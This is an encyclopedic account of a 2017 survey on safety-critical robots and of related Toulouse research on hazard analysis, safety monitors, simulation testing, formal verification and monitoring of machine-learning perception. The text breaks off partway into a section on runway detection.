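# "Safety-Critical Advanced Robots" (2017): the survey by Guiochet, Machin and Waeselynck and its reception

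## The survey, its authors and the safety concepts behind it

*Safety-critical advanced robots* (2017) is a survey article by Jérémie Guiochet, Mathilde Machin and Hélène Waeselynck on how to keep autonomous robots from harming people. It appeared in the journal *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, volume 94, pages 43 to 52. Guiochet uses "advanced robots" to mean machines that interact with people and carry out tasks in homes, hospitals and workplaces. The survey's methods come from dependable computing, the branch of computer science that studies when people can justifiably trust a computer system to do its job. They include hazard analysis (the systematic search for situations that can lead to harm), fault removal, fault tolerance and verification. The survey also covers open challenges, including components built with machine learning. This account is based on other works, several by the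 same authors, rather than on the survey's text.

### The authors

The survey came out of LAAS-CNRS, the Laboratory for Analysis and Architecture of Systems in Toulouse, which is part of the French national research center CNRS. Guiochet is a professor of computer science at the University of Toulouse and does his research in the laboratory's group for dependable computing and fault tolerance. On his LAAS-CNRS homepage he divides that research into three lines:

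- **Risk analysis and safety arguments.** Guiochet studies which models of a robot's behavior, and of its dealings with people, suit an analysis early in development. He also studies how to handle uncertainty in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.
- **Runtime monitoring.** A monitor watches the robot while it works and intervenes when danger is near.
- **Testing.** The set of possible inputs to a robot is infinite, and nobody can run truly hazardous scenarios with the real machine, so Guiochet and his colleagues test robots in generated virtual worlds.

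Waeselynck came to robots from software testing. According to her LAAS-CNRS biography, she completed a doctorate on the statistical testing of safety-critical software in 1993, then worked on validating and certifying railway systems at INRETS, the French transport research institute. She joined the Toulouse group in 1996 and later became its head. Industrial partners have given her access to software from the aviation, space, rail and nuclear industries, whose safety methods roboticists now try to adopt.

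Machin finished a doctorate in Toulouse two years before the survey appeared. The thesis, which LAAS-CNRS lists among its publications on safety monitors, is about synthesizing safety rules for critical autonomous systems. Machin and Dufossé (2014), in *Safety rule synthesis*, had already released software for this, and said they wanted to avoid restricting what the system can do. From 2021 on, Guiochet and Waeselynck extended the monitoring work to machine-learning perception, according to the LAAS-CNRS directory page *Jérémie Guiochet*.

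### Faults, errors and failures

The field's vocabulary owes much to the same laboratory, where Jean-Claude Laprie worked. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Because the trust must be justified, a robot that has avoided failure only by luck does not qualify. Since most systems sometimes fail, the paper adds a criterion for deciding whether a system is still dependable: its failures must be no more frequent or severe than is acceptable.

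Safety is one attribute of dependability, alongside availability, reliability, integrity and maintainability. It means the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. The attributes can conflict, and Avižienis and colleagues give availability and safety as an example. A delivery robot that stays on its charger will not hit anyone, but it also makes no deliveries.

A *failure* occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error. For example, a warehouse robot that measures distances with a laser scanner might have a line of code that discards very short readings as noise and keeps the previous distance instead. That line is a fault, but it is dormant and does no damage until something comes that close to the scanner, which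 may take months.

Then a worker steps out from behind a shelf, 40 centimeters away. The scanner measures the distance correctly, but the program discards the reading, so the robot's memory still holds the old value of three meters. The fault is now active, and the wrong distance estimate is the error. The speed controller uses this estimate and keeps the wheels turning, which leads to the failure, a collision with the worker.

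An error does not always end that way. The worker might step back, so that a new reading replaces the bad value before the controller uses it, or a second sensor might contradict it. The chain repeats at every level of a machine. When the distance program outputs a wrong number, that is a failure of the program but an external fault for the speed controller that receives it. Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where the engineer draws the boundary of the system.

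A system can meet its specification and still fail because the specification left something out. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis that Waeselynck and Guiochet supervised, recounts an accident that could be of this kind. In 2016 a security robot patrolling a shopping center in Silicon Valley did not detect a toddler who had fallen to the ground, and it drove into him, causing a minor injury. In the vocabulary above, the collision was the failure, and the error was the child's absence from the robot's representation of its surroundings. The fault might have been in a sensor, in the code, or in requirements that did not cover people lying on the floor.

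*Hazard* is a looser term. In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) points out that the standard definition, a "potential source of harm", can refer to a cause as well as a consequence. For the warehouse robot, one analyst could list the wrong distance estimate as the hazard, while another could list the collision. Guiochet concludes that choosing the right level of description takes considerable expertise, even with a well-guided method.

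### Four means of dependability

Avižienis and colleagues group the techniques for achieving dependability into four means. The table applies each of them to the warehouse robot.

| Means | Aim | Example on the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fault prevention | Keep faults from getting into the system | A coding rule forbids programs to discard a sensor reading silently |
| Fault removal | Find faults and correct them | A tester puts an obstacle 40 centimeters from the scanner, sees the wrong estimate, and the programmer repairs the line |
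| Fault forecasting | Estimate how many faults there are or will be, and their likely consequences | An analyst asks what follows if the distance estimate is too high, and arrives at a collision |
| Fault tolerance | Avoid failures although faults remain | A separate proximity sensor cuts the speed whatever the distance program reports |

Hazard analysis belongs mainly to forecasting. Some techniques, such as failure mode and effects analysis, start from a known deviation and trace its effects. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and traces back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Masson also places HAZOP-UML under forecasting. This is Guiochet's method of applying guide words such as "no" or "late" to diagrams of a robot's tasks and interactions.

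Testing and formal verification are both methods of fault removal. Engineers check whether the system has a required property, trace any violation to its fault and correct it. They then check again, since a repair can introduce new faults. In testing, they run the system on selected inputs and judge the outputs. Testers call the difficulty of judging outputs the oracle problem. It is hard to solve for robots because several routes across a room may all be acceptable.

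Formal verification uses mathematics instead of trial runs to show that a system has a required property. A model checker explores every state that a model of the system can reach, while a theorem prover derives the property by logical inference. The result covers all executions of the model, which no practical amount of testing can do for a robot, but it applies to the robot only as far as the model matches it. Masson warns that such models are hard to build for autonomous systems because a model accurate enough to be useful may have too many states for the checker to explore.

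Monitoring is a form of fault tolerance, which means detecting an error and recovering from it. A safety monitor checks safety conditions while the robot runs and triggers a corrective action, such as braking, when the robot comes close to violating one. Engineers can build the monitor into the control software, which gives it more information and more ways to intervene, or keep it separate, which makes errors in the main software less likely to spread to it. A separate monitor's observations must also be independent of that software. If the warehouse robot's monitor took its distances from the faulty program, it would use the same three-meter figure as the speed controller and would not brake.

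Avižienis and colleagues argue that the four means work well only when all are combined, because each is imperfect. Design rules do not prevent every fault, testing misses some of those that remain, and components bought from outside usually contain faults too. Designers therefore need to forecast the remaining faults and tolerate them. The tolerance mechanisms may also contain faults, so they need testing and analysis as well. The Toulouse group organizes its own research in this way. Its LAAS-CNRS web page, *Dependable Computing and Fault Tolerance*, lists safety monitors under "architecture", which combines prevention and tolerance, and simulation-based testing and safety arguments under "analysis", which combines removal and forecasting.

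### Why robots need adapted methods

Engineers already use risk analysis on aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. Guiochet argues in the 2016 paper that they must extend or adapt these methods for robots, partly because of how robots make decisions. A robot's software includes planners and other mechanisms that choose what to do next, and the same robot may act differently on two runs of the same task. Masson attributes most of this variation to concurrency, meaning that many programs run at once and the order of their steps can change. Guiochet holds that non-deterministic software and the presence of users limit quantitative risk analysis, which needs a probability for each event.

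A robot's surroundings create another difficulty. A train runs on a fixed track, whereas a robot in a hospital corridor meets beds, visitors and half-open doors in arrangements that no designer listed in advance. Guiochet considers testing insufficient in such settings because nobody can guarantee that the tests cover all the main scenarios. The same deviation from the planned task may even have different consequences in a dim room than in a bright one.

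An emergency stop makes many machines safe, but it can endanger someone in physical contact with a robot. Guiochet's running example is MIRAS, a robotic walker for elderly people with gait and orientation problems. It has a mobile base and a moving handlebar, and it helps patients to stand up, walk and sit down. If the robot starts to help a patient up when its battery is too low, it stops partway and the patient may lose balance or fall, most probably back onto the seat. Masson makes a related point from a 2010 study of robot accidents by Malm and colleagues. Most accidents in human-robot interaction crush a person against an object, and a robot that shuts down leaves the person stuck there.

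Standards were of limited help when Guiochet wrote. Some manufacturers followed the European machinery rules, which do not fully apply when a robot and a person touch. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, was also hard to apply to machines with uncertain behavior. It grades safety functions by integrity level, from 1 to 4, and recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. Newer standards covered personal care robots and industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Medical robots had no standard of their own and counted as active medical devices. All these documents recommended risk management in general terms, but Guiochet found no specific guidelines in them on risk analysis techniques.

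Part of this argument applies to complex software of any kind. Avižienis and colleagues observed in 2004 that most faults left in large programs are elusive, meaning that they appear only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests and are hard to reproduce. They also reported that assigning a probability to safety with respect to accidental development faults was widely considered unfeasible or uninformative. Both problems affect airliner software too. Robots differ more clearly in their open environment and the people in it, who lean on the machine, walk into its path or let go of its handles at the wrong moment. Guiochet therefore wanted a method that treats human activity as a source of hazard and that analysts can use at the start of a project, when there is usually no precise description of the robot's behavior.

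## Case studies and tests of hazard analysis, monitoring and verification

### HAZOP-UML on three robots

Engineers have used HAZOP since the 1970s to look for hazards in chemical plants. They combine each parameter of the process, such as temperature or flow, with a list of guide words. "Temperature" and "more" give a temperature that is too high, while "flow" and "reverse" give a product running backward through a pipe. The results depend heavily on the choice of parameters, and a robot that helps people out of a chair has no obvious counterpart to flow. Guiochet therefore takes the parameters from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a notation that many software engineers already use to describe their systems.

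An analyst first draws a model of the robot's tasks and checks it with people who know the application, who for the MIRAS walker included hospital doctors. Each task has preconditions that must hold at the start, postconditions that must hold at the end, and invariants that must hold throughout. When MIRAS helps a patient to stand up, for example, the robot must start out in front of the patient, and the patient must hold both handles the whole time. The analyst then combines every condition with every guide word that applies to conditions. Standing up has nine conditions and there are six such guide words, which makes 54 deviations to consider. A longer list of guide words covers the messages that the robot and the person exchange, which can come too early, in the wrong order or with too high a value.

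Each deviation that makes sense gets a row in a table. The low-battery case from MIRAS looks like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The battery has enough charge for this task and for helping the patient to sit down again |
| Guide word | No |
| Deviation | The charge is too low, but the robot starts the operation anyway |
| Effect on the task | The robot stops partway |
| Effect in the real world | The patient loses balance or falls |
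| Severity of this hazard | Severe |
| Possible causes | Hardware or software failure, or an error in the specification |
| Recommendation | Work out the worst-case power consumption beforehand, and use the lower bound of the estimated charge |

The next row applies "other than" to the same condition. The battery has enough charge, but the robot does not start because its estimate of the charge is wrong. The patient is confused but unhurt, so the analyst recommended nothing. The two rows conflict, because a robot that relies on the lower bound of its charge estimate will fail to start more often.

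Guiochet reports results for MIRAS and for two mobile robots with arms, built to work near people in factories. The two are called PHRIENDS and SAPHARI here, after their European research projects. The table shows the sums of his figures for task conditions and messages.

| Robot | Deviations considered | Given a concrete meaning | Led to a recommendation | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS | 1,694 | 768 | 394 | 21 |
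| MIRAS | 993 | 297 | 157 | 16 |
| SAPHARI | 2,520 | 152 | 86 | 28 |

One analyst did most of the work on each robot in less than half a month. That is little time for a safety study, and it answers the concern that there would be too many combinations to manage. The middle columns are harder to interpret. The PHRIENDS analyst found a concrete meaning for 45% of the deviations and the SAPHARI analyst for only 6%, yet SAPHARI produced the longest list of hazards. Both the robots and the analysts differed, and the method evidently leaves a lot to the analyst's judgment.

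To validate HAZOP-UML, Guiochet compared it with an ordinary workshop in which a safety analyst and robotics experts had looked for hazards in MIRAS. The workshop found six hazards. HAZOP-UML found those six and ten more. One of the ten, which appears in a single row of the analysis, was that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The result is useful, but the workshop was a lighter method, and the laboratory that developed HAZOP-UML ran the comparison. Nobody knows how many hazards both approaches missed, and Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds them all. HAZOP-UML also leaves out machine hazards such as electric shock, which existing standards cover.

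Guide-word methods are still used for new robots. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), by Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, analyzes MammoBot, a prototype whose two arms support patients who cannot hold the posture a breast X-ray requires. Radiographers cannot hold these patients themselves because of the radiation. The team worked out the procedure with clinicians, roboticists and people with limited mobility, then applied SHARD, a relative of HAZOP with five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value). They also used STPA, which treats people and software as controllers and looks for commands that would be unsafe in a given situation.

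Many of the hazards Stefanakos and colleagues found arose without a broken part, when someone acted too soon, two steps were out of sync, or a person misread the system's state. Guiochet had objected that STPA does not model scenarios and that treating users as controllers is unclear for human-robot interaction. Stefanakos and colleagues partly avoid this problem by drawing the whole procedure first. Their findings are still predictions about a prototype, and only use with patients could show which hazards matter most.

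### Deriving rules for a safety monitor

Some hazards call for a design change or an operating rule. For the rest, engineers can use a safety monitor, which needs exact rules for when and how to intervene. The Toulouse group's method for deriving these rules is SMOF (Safety Monitoring Framework). In *SMOF*, Machin, Guiochet and colleagues (2018) built the method around the idea of a safety margin.

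The engineer first rewrites a hazard as a safety condition on quantities that the monitor can measure, for example that the speed *v* stays below a limit. Any state that breaks the condition counts as catastrophic, and SMOF treats it as irreversible. The margin is a band just inside the limit. States in this band are warning states, and the robot must pass through one before it reaches a catastrophic state. An intervention is an action the monitor can take in a warning state, such as engaging the brakes. The engineer describes each intervention by its effect and the conditions under which it works. Brakes keep a heavy platform below the limit only if the monitor engages them as soon as the speed enters the band.

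SMOF then searches for a strategy, which assigns interventions to warning states. It uses the model checker NuSMV to test candidates against two requirements:

- **Safety:** AG(¬*cata*). On every path (A) and at all times (G), the robot is not in a catastrophic state.
- **Permissiveness:** AG(EF *s*), for every state *s* that is not catastrophic. Wherever the robot is, at least one path (E) still leads sooner or later (F) to *s*.

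Without the permissiveness requirement, a monitor that never released the brakes would pass.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements conflict. Suppose a warehouse robot drives at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s², and its monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react. The robot covers 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 m before the brakes engage and 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m while braking, so it needs 1.05 m to stop. The rule could be to brake when an obstacle ahead is 1.05 m away.

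That is enough for a wall, but a person may be walking toward the robot. At 5 km/h, a person covers about 1.67 m in the 1.2 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the threshold has to grow to 2.72 m. The larger threshold makes the rule safer but not permissive. Suppose the robot has to stop 1.2 m from a packing table to make a delivery, which the smaller threshold allows. With the larger threshold, a monitor that cannot tell a table from a person stops the robot 1.67 m away, too far to deliver. A milder intervention can help. If the monitor first slows the robot to 0.5 m/s, the robot can stop in 0.18 m, and the threshold for a full stop falls to about 0.92 m even with someone approaching.

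Masson faced this conflict with a real robot, which the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of runway lamps at night. A HAZOP-UML study covered 1,623 deviations and identified ten serious hazards. Operating rules and mechanical design addressed six. The monitor had to handle the other four: excessive speed, an operator who cannot locate the robot to clear the runway, entry into a prohibited zone, and collision.

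Collision was the difficult hazard because the robot's light sensor sits on an arm that passes 15 to 20 cm above the lamps. The robot therefore has to work close to obstacles, and its two laser scanners could not distinguish a lamp from a person. With a full stop as the only intervention, SMOF found no strategy that was both safe and permissive. The solution added a third scanner, mounted on the arm, and a second intervention that keeps the robot from steering toward the lamps. Masson had to relax the permissiveness requirement for the prohibited zone. A robot that has stopped at the edge of the zone stays there until an operator moves it.

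SMOF also reached its limits on this robot. A first model, with a single obstacle, had 16 warning states. A more realistic model, with several obstacles of different sizes, had 94, and SMOF could not compute the strategies in a reasonable time. A faster search finished in four minutes but found no strategy. Masson then wrote one by hand, based on the simpler model, and NuSMV confirmed that it was safe and permissive.

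SMOF's first industrial case was a factory robot from the German company Kuka. In *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016) derived 13 safety conditions from the robot's hazard analysis, and the monitor could handle seven of them. One was that the arm must stay folded while the platform moves fast. A strategy of braking alone was safe but not permissive, so the engineers also needed an intervention that locks the arm.

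The third robot is a livestock feeder made by Kuhn, according to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*. When SMOF finds no solution, the same page says, it is often because every harmless state is required to stay reachable. In *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems*, Masson, Guiochet and colleagues (2018) instead based the requirement on the tasks a robot has to do, and found more strategies. The three applications are good evidence that engineers can use SMOF on industrial machines early enough to change the design. They cannot be used to determine how many accidents the monitors prevent, because that would take a record of similar robots working with and without monitors.

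### Testing in virtual worlds

The group's simulation studies come closer to measurement. In *Can Robot Navigation Bugs be Found in Simulation?* (2017), Sotiropoulos, Guiochet and colleagues studied bugs that programmers had already fixed in the navigation software of Mana, an experimental outdoor robot at LAAS-CNRS. Mana's path planner follows an algorithm that NASA developed for Mars rovers. They identified 33 bugs in the software's history of fewer than 400 recorded changes and asked whether a test in a simple simulator could have exposed each one. The simulator left out slippery ground, the forces between wheels and soil and, at first, inertia.

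Sotiropoulos and colleagues reproduced 11 of the 33 bugs in simulation, judged another 21 reproducible in theory, and ruled out only one, which involved mechanical vibration while the robot turned on the spot. Eleven of those 21 were ordinary programming errors such as memory leaks, which other tools find more easily. The rest affected a function that no longer existed, a sensor that the simulator lacked, or an unrealistic configuration of the planner. They conclude that many navigation bugs can be reproduced without simulating physics accurately. The conclusion is plausible, but they demonstrated it for only a third of the sample. The sample also includes only bugs that somebody had noticed, and bugs that depend on unusual physical conditions may be more likely to go unnoticed.

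The study also showed how much a test can miss if it checks only for collisions. Some bugs made the robot circle until time ran out, or reach its destination but report that it was blocked. Others kept it from stopping immediately after it detected an error. The group therefore proposed five kinds of automatic check: requirements for each phase of a mission, limits on movement, catastrophic events, correct behavior after an error report, and accuracy of perception.

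They applied these checks to Oz, a commercial weeding robot from the French company Naïo Technologies with about 151,000 lines of code. *The virtual lands of Oz* (Robert, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2020) describes the study, and *Testing an agriculture robot in virtual crop fields* (Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues, 2019) gives its main numbers. A program generated 80 random missions in small fields of one to three crop rows, with varying terrain, weeds and gaps between plants. The robot's real software ran each mission five times, for a total of 400 runs. Meanwhile, Naïo held five half-day test sessions in real fields and recorded 23 navigation failures, without the Toulouse team knowing what it had found.

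In simulation, 48% of the runs failed at least one check. The team traced the failures to their causes and compared these with the causes of failures in Naïo's field tests. The causes found in simulation accounted for 87% of the field failures. A problem with U-turns caused 65% of the field failures and 75% of the simulated ones, and Naïo had to redevelop the U-turn function entirely. The simulation also exposed a problem that the field tests had not, and Naïo revised its conditions of use to leave more room for turning. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, Naïo confirmed this finding.

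This is the strongest evidence in the group's work on testing, because the field results give an independent standard. The simulator hid one problem because its camera images were too clear, and another, involving skidding and sliding, because its physics was simplified. Other failures occurred only in simulation. A bug in the simulator spoiled some stops, and the robot briefly exceeded its speed limit because the simulator ignored engine braking. The 48% is therefore a poor guide to how often Oz fails on a farm. The figure also depends on which fields the program generated, since the robot presumably spends much of its time turning in small fields.

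The same robot can also pass a test and then fail it in the same virtual field. Robert, Guiochet and Waeselynck (2020), in *Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation*, used a weeding robot to study how many runs it takes to expose a fault and whether it is better to repeat a test or generate a new virtual world.

Suppose that a fault can appear in only 1% of worlds, and in 30% of runs in those worlds. Running 80 worlds five times each gives about a 49% chance of seeing the fault at least once, while running 400 worlds once each gives about a 70% chance. Testing more worlds is therefore better for finding such a fault, but repeated runs matter for checking the repair. If the repair had no effect, the programmer would need 13 runs in an affected world to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 1%.

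However many runs the testers choose, they sample a space they defined themselves, so passing every run cannot rule out a fault triggered by something nobody put into the generator, such as mud, glare or another kind of obstacle.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification checks all the behaviours of a model rather than a sample of them. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019), a survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, argued that testing and simulation alone cannot provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots. By then, researchers had used many different logics and tools to apply formal methods to control algorithms for surgical robots, pilotless aircraft, a domestic assistant, swarms and robot soccer.

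A proof of this kind shows that a model *M* satisfies a property *φ*, written *M* ⊨ *φ*, so its value for the real robot depends on what the engineers put into *M* and how they worded *φ*. This also applies to the strategies that SMOF produces, which NuSMV proves will keep the modeled robot out of catastrophic states if the sensor readings are correct and the brakes work as described.

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) illustrates the gap between model and machine. It added a verified safety component to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The robot's navigation software, which nobody has formally verified, runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework that connects a robot's programs. The safety component is a very small program that runs alongside the navigation software and has a single rule, to stop the robot when an obstacle is within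 5 cm. A third program passes on the navigation software's speed commands unless the safety component has requested a stop, in which case it sends a speed of zero.

Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker to prove that whenever the safety program registers "too close", it eventually registers "stopped". They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the third program outputs only zero speed after a stop request and otherwise forwards commands unchanged. They then tested the system in simulation and in a laboratory, where they moved cones and barrels into the robot's path. The robot stopped every time. In simulation, the safety component had to step in repeatedly even after they had adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot away from obstacles.

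The proofs nevertheless establish less than they appear to. The robot was required to stop immediately, but the model checker cannot express explicit time limits, so the proved property is only that the robot stops at some point. A robot with the brakes from the warehouse illustration can stop within 5 cm only if it is moving slower than about 0.19 m/s. At 1.5 m/s it would hit the obstacle, and the proved property would still hold. The safety program also registers "stopped" right after it sends the command, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped. The Dafny proof covers a model of the third program rather than its Python code.

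Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and present the system as a proof of concept. They note that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe, for instance if it stops near something hazardous. They also ran the safety component on the same computer as the navigation software and used the same laser scanner for both, although they want full separation in a final version. The model does not include the scanner's data, and the program simply receives "too close" as a fact, so if the scanner misses an obstacle, the verified program will not stop the robot for it.

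## Experiments on machine-learning perception

The Safe-ROS proof did not cover the sensor data. That gap is wider when a robot interprets its surroundings with a neural network, a program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Guiochet, Waeselynck and their colleagues have measured how well safety monitors work for such models. So far, the monitors miss many errors and reject many correct outputs.

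### Why learned components are hard to assure

In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues name four difficulties, including the lack of a clear specification. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, which is why engineers use machine learning for the task. Testers can therefore check the model against labeled examples, but not against a full statement of what it should do.

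The models are also opaque. A network computes its answer from a very large number of numerical weights, so an engineer cannot trace a wrong answer to a faulty line of code and repair it, as they would in ordinary fault removal. Testing also cannot cover a meaningful share of the possible inputs. Even a tiny color image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows more than 10^7000 different images.

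The fourth difficulty is overconfidence. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, usually gives each answer a confidence score, but the score can be close to 100% even when the answer is wrong. So a robot cannot protect itself just by ignoring low-scoring answers. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that preventing, removing and forecasting faults before deployment is often not enough, and that these systems need fault tolerance while they run.

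The monitors described so far rely on quantities that a simple sensor can measure, such as the distance to an obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues give a contrasting example of a car that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser signal does not show which of the two is ahead, so a rule based on it would have to stop the car for everything. The camera image contains this information, but nobody can write a useful safety rule about raw pixel values, so a neural network has to supply the label "pedestrian".

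A classic monitor that uses this label inherits the network's mistakes. Suppose the warehouse robot gets a camera and a model that distinguishes people from tables, and its monitor now brakes at 2.72 m for a person and at 1.05 m for a table. If the model labels an approaching worker as a table, the monitor does not brake until the worker is 1.05 m away, which is too late for the robot to stop in time. The rule is correct and the brakes work, but the monitor fails because it relies on the model it is supposed to check.

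*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) states the problem formally. Engineers have proved a controller *g*\* safe with perfect perception *h*\*. The proof no longer guarantees safety once a real network *h* replaces *h*\*, because the network may, for instance, misplace a lane in fog. The task is to find a new controller that is safe with *h* from every permitted starting state and in every permitted environment. The controller should also interfere as little as possible, a softer condition that is hard to express as a number. Like SMOF's permissiveness requirement, this condition rules out a car that always brakes.

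### Five design questions

Ferreira and colleagues organize their survey around five questions: which threats a monitor should address, how to derive its requirements, how to detect errors, how to recover from them, and how to evaluate the result.

*Threats* are the kinds of input that can cause a model to make errors. Some are ordinary inputs that resemble the training data. Others are novel, such as a dog on the road when the model has no category for dogs. Inputs can also shift, as when fog or a damaged sensor changes the image, or when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar state, such as an overturned truck. An attacker can manipulate the input, for example by painting black lines on a road so that a model identifies them as a lane. Researchers often call novel, shifted and manipulated inputs out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

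*Requirements* still start from a hazard analysis such as HAZOP-UML, but it is hard to translate "do not hit a person" into conditions on a network's inputs and outputs. Most researchers instead use a general condition, which is to reject the model's output whenever it is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues would like monitors to draw more on the hazard analysis. They cite work by Dreossi and colleagues in which the errors of a car's obstacle detector were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances, so a monitor could concentrate on those situations.

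For *detection*, a monitor can look in four places:

| What the monitor checks | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's inputs | Compare an image's brightness or noise with the training images | Engineers can build it without access to the model | It cannot tell whether the model copes with an unusual image |
| The model's internal values | Compare activity in one layer of the network with patterns recorded in training | It reflects what this particular model has learned | The best layer to watch varies, and processing can be slow |
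| The model's outputs | Look for an object that flickers in and out of successive video frames | It concerns the result that the robot will use | Outputs carry less detail, and confidence scores can mislead |
| Other sensors | Compare a detected obstacle with laser measurements | The evidence comes from a separate source | It helps with positions and shapes, but not with purely semantic labels |

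Checking against another sensor comes closest to the independence that a separate safety monitor needs, but a laser cannot confirm the meaning of a traffic sign. Engineers can also train a model to estimate its own uncertainty. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the available approximations are either too slow for a robot or not reliable enough for safety. The researchers do not rank the methods, because published experiments use different tests and their results often conflict.

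*Recovery* is what the robot does after an alarm, such as switching to a simpler controller, using a backup sensor, cleaning up the image or handing control to a person. Most studies cover only the alarm.

An evaluation has to show that a safety monitor keeps the system out of dangerous states, lets it work, and runs fast enough on the available hardware. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for the first two aims. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost.

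An illustration with invented numbers shows the simplest version, in which every wrong output counts as equally dangerous. A model processes 1,000 images and gets 50 wrong. Its monitor catches 80% of the errors and rejects 4% of the correct outputs:

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong outputs | 40 | 10 |
| 950 correct outputs | 38 | 912 |

The safety gain is 4% of all images, the residual hazard 1% and the availability cost 3.8%. The error rate among the outputs the robot uses falls from 5% to about 1.1%. But almost half of the 78 alarms are false, because correct outputs are much more common than errors.

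### Benchmarks from 2021 to 2024

Real monitors did much worse than this in the group's first benchmark. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) compared three monitors, one that examined a network's inputs, one its internal values and one its outputs. The networks recognized either German traffic signs or the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The team built 79 test sets that mixed ordinary images with images from new categories or images affected by noise, severe sensor failures, changed conditions or attacks. They scored the monitors on a scale from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right).

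On new categories, the scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. Under changed conditions they were erratic, with the input monitor scoring 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. Across all the tests, Ferreira and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three monitors and judged them no more accurate than random alarms.

The monitors also lowered performance on ordinary traffic signs. The classifier scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor, because false alarms canceled correct answers. Monitoring took about 96% of the computing time. These figures come from a very small network, and Ferreira and colleagues had to choose some of the alarm thresholds themselves. They also set up the monitors using only ordinary images, whereas the developers of one monitor had calibrated it on out-of-distribution images. This made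 the test harder but closer to real use, where nobody knows in advance what unusual inputs will occur.

One possible response was to build better detectors of unusual inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that this is the wrong target. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

*D*<sub>*f*</sub> = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

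A safety monitor should reject inputs that the model gets wrong, whereas an out-of-distribution detector rejects inputs unlike the training data. These two sets of inputs overlap only partly. In one example, a network classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and still 80.4% after moderate brightening. A detector that rejected all the brightened images and no ordinary ones would discard about four correct answers for each error it stopped, and it would let through every error on the ordinary images.

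To test the argument, Guérin and colleagues combined 27 out-of-distribution test sets with two types of network, giving 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were out-of-distribution, they could simulate a perfect detector. For new categories, this detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in at least half of the scenarios. It did worse on changed conditions and attacks. They also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on detecting out-of-distribution inputs or actual errors.

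This is a stronger result than another poor score for an existing monitor, because no improvement in out-of-distribution detection can exceed the limit set by a perfect detector. Their remedy for one part of the problem had a modest effect. When they built one monitor using only the training images that the model classified correctly, it caught 77% of errors, up from 75%, and its precision (the share of alarms that were justified) barely changed.

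Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), Dang, Delmas and colleagues studied this choice with 24 monitors and nine threats. They set each threshold using ordinary images, either alone or with examples of the threat being tested, of the other eight threats, or of all nine.

Thresholds worked best when the tuning data contained the threat that the monitor would later face and no others. That is awkward, because engineers who knew the threat would normally add examples of it to the model's own training data. Adding the other eight threats did not prepare the monitors for an unknown one. For that case, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on ordinary images alone and maximizing this measure:

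g-mean = √(share of errors rejected × share of correct outputs accepted)

The monitor in the illustration has a g-mean of √(0.80 × 0.96), or about 0.88. A monitor that rejects everything catches all the errors but has a g-mean of zero. When the team first tuned thresholds with the more common F1 score instead, 116 of 864 experiments ended with a monitor that rejected every image.

### Finding a runway

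All three benchmarks used small images and classification tasks. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic problem, locating the runway in a picture taken from a landing aircraft. They trained a network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others.

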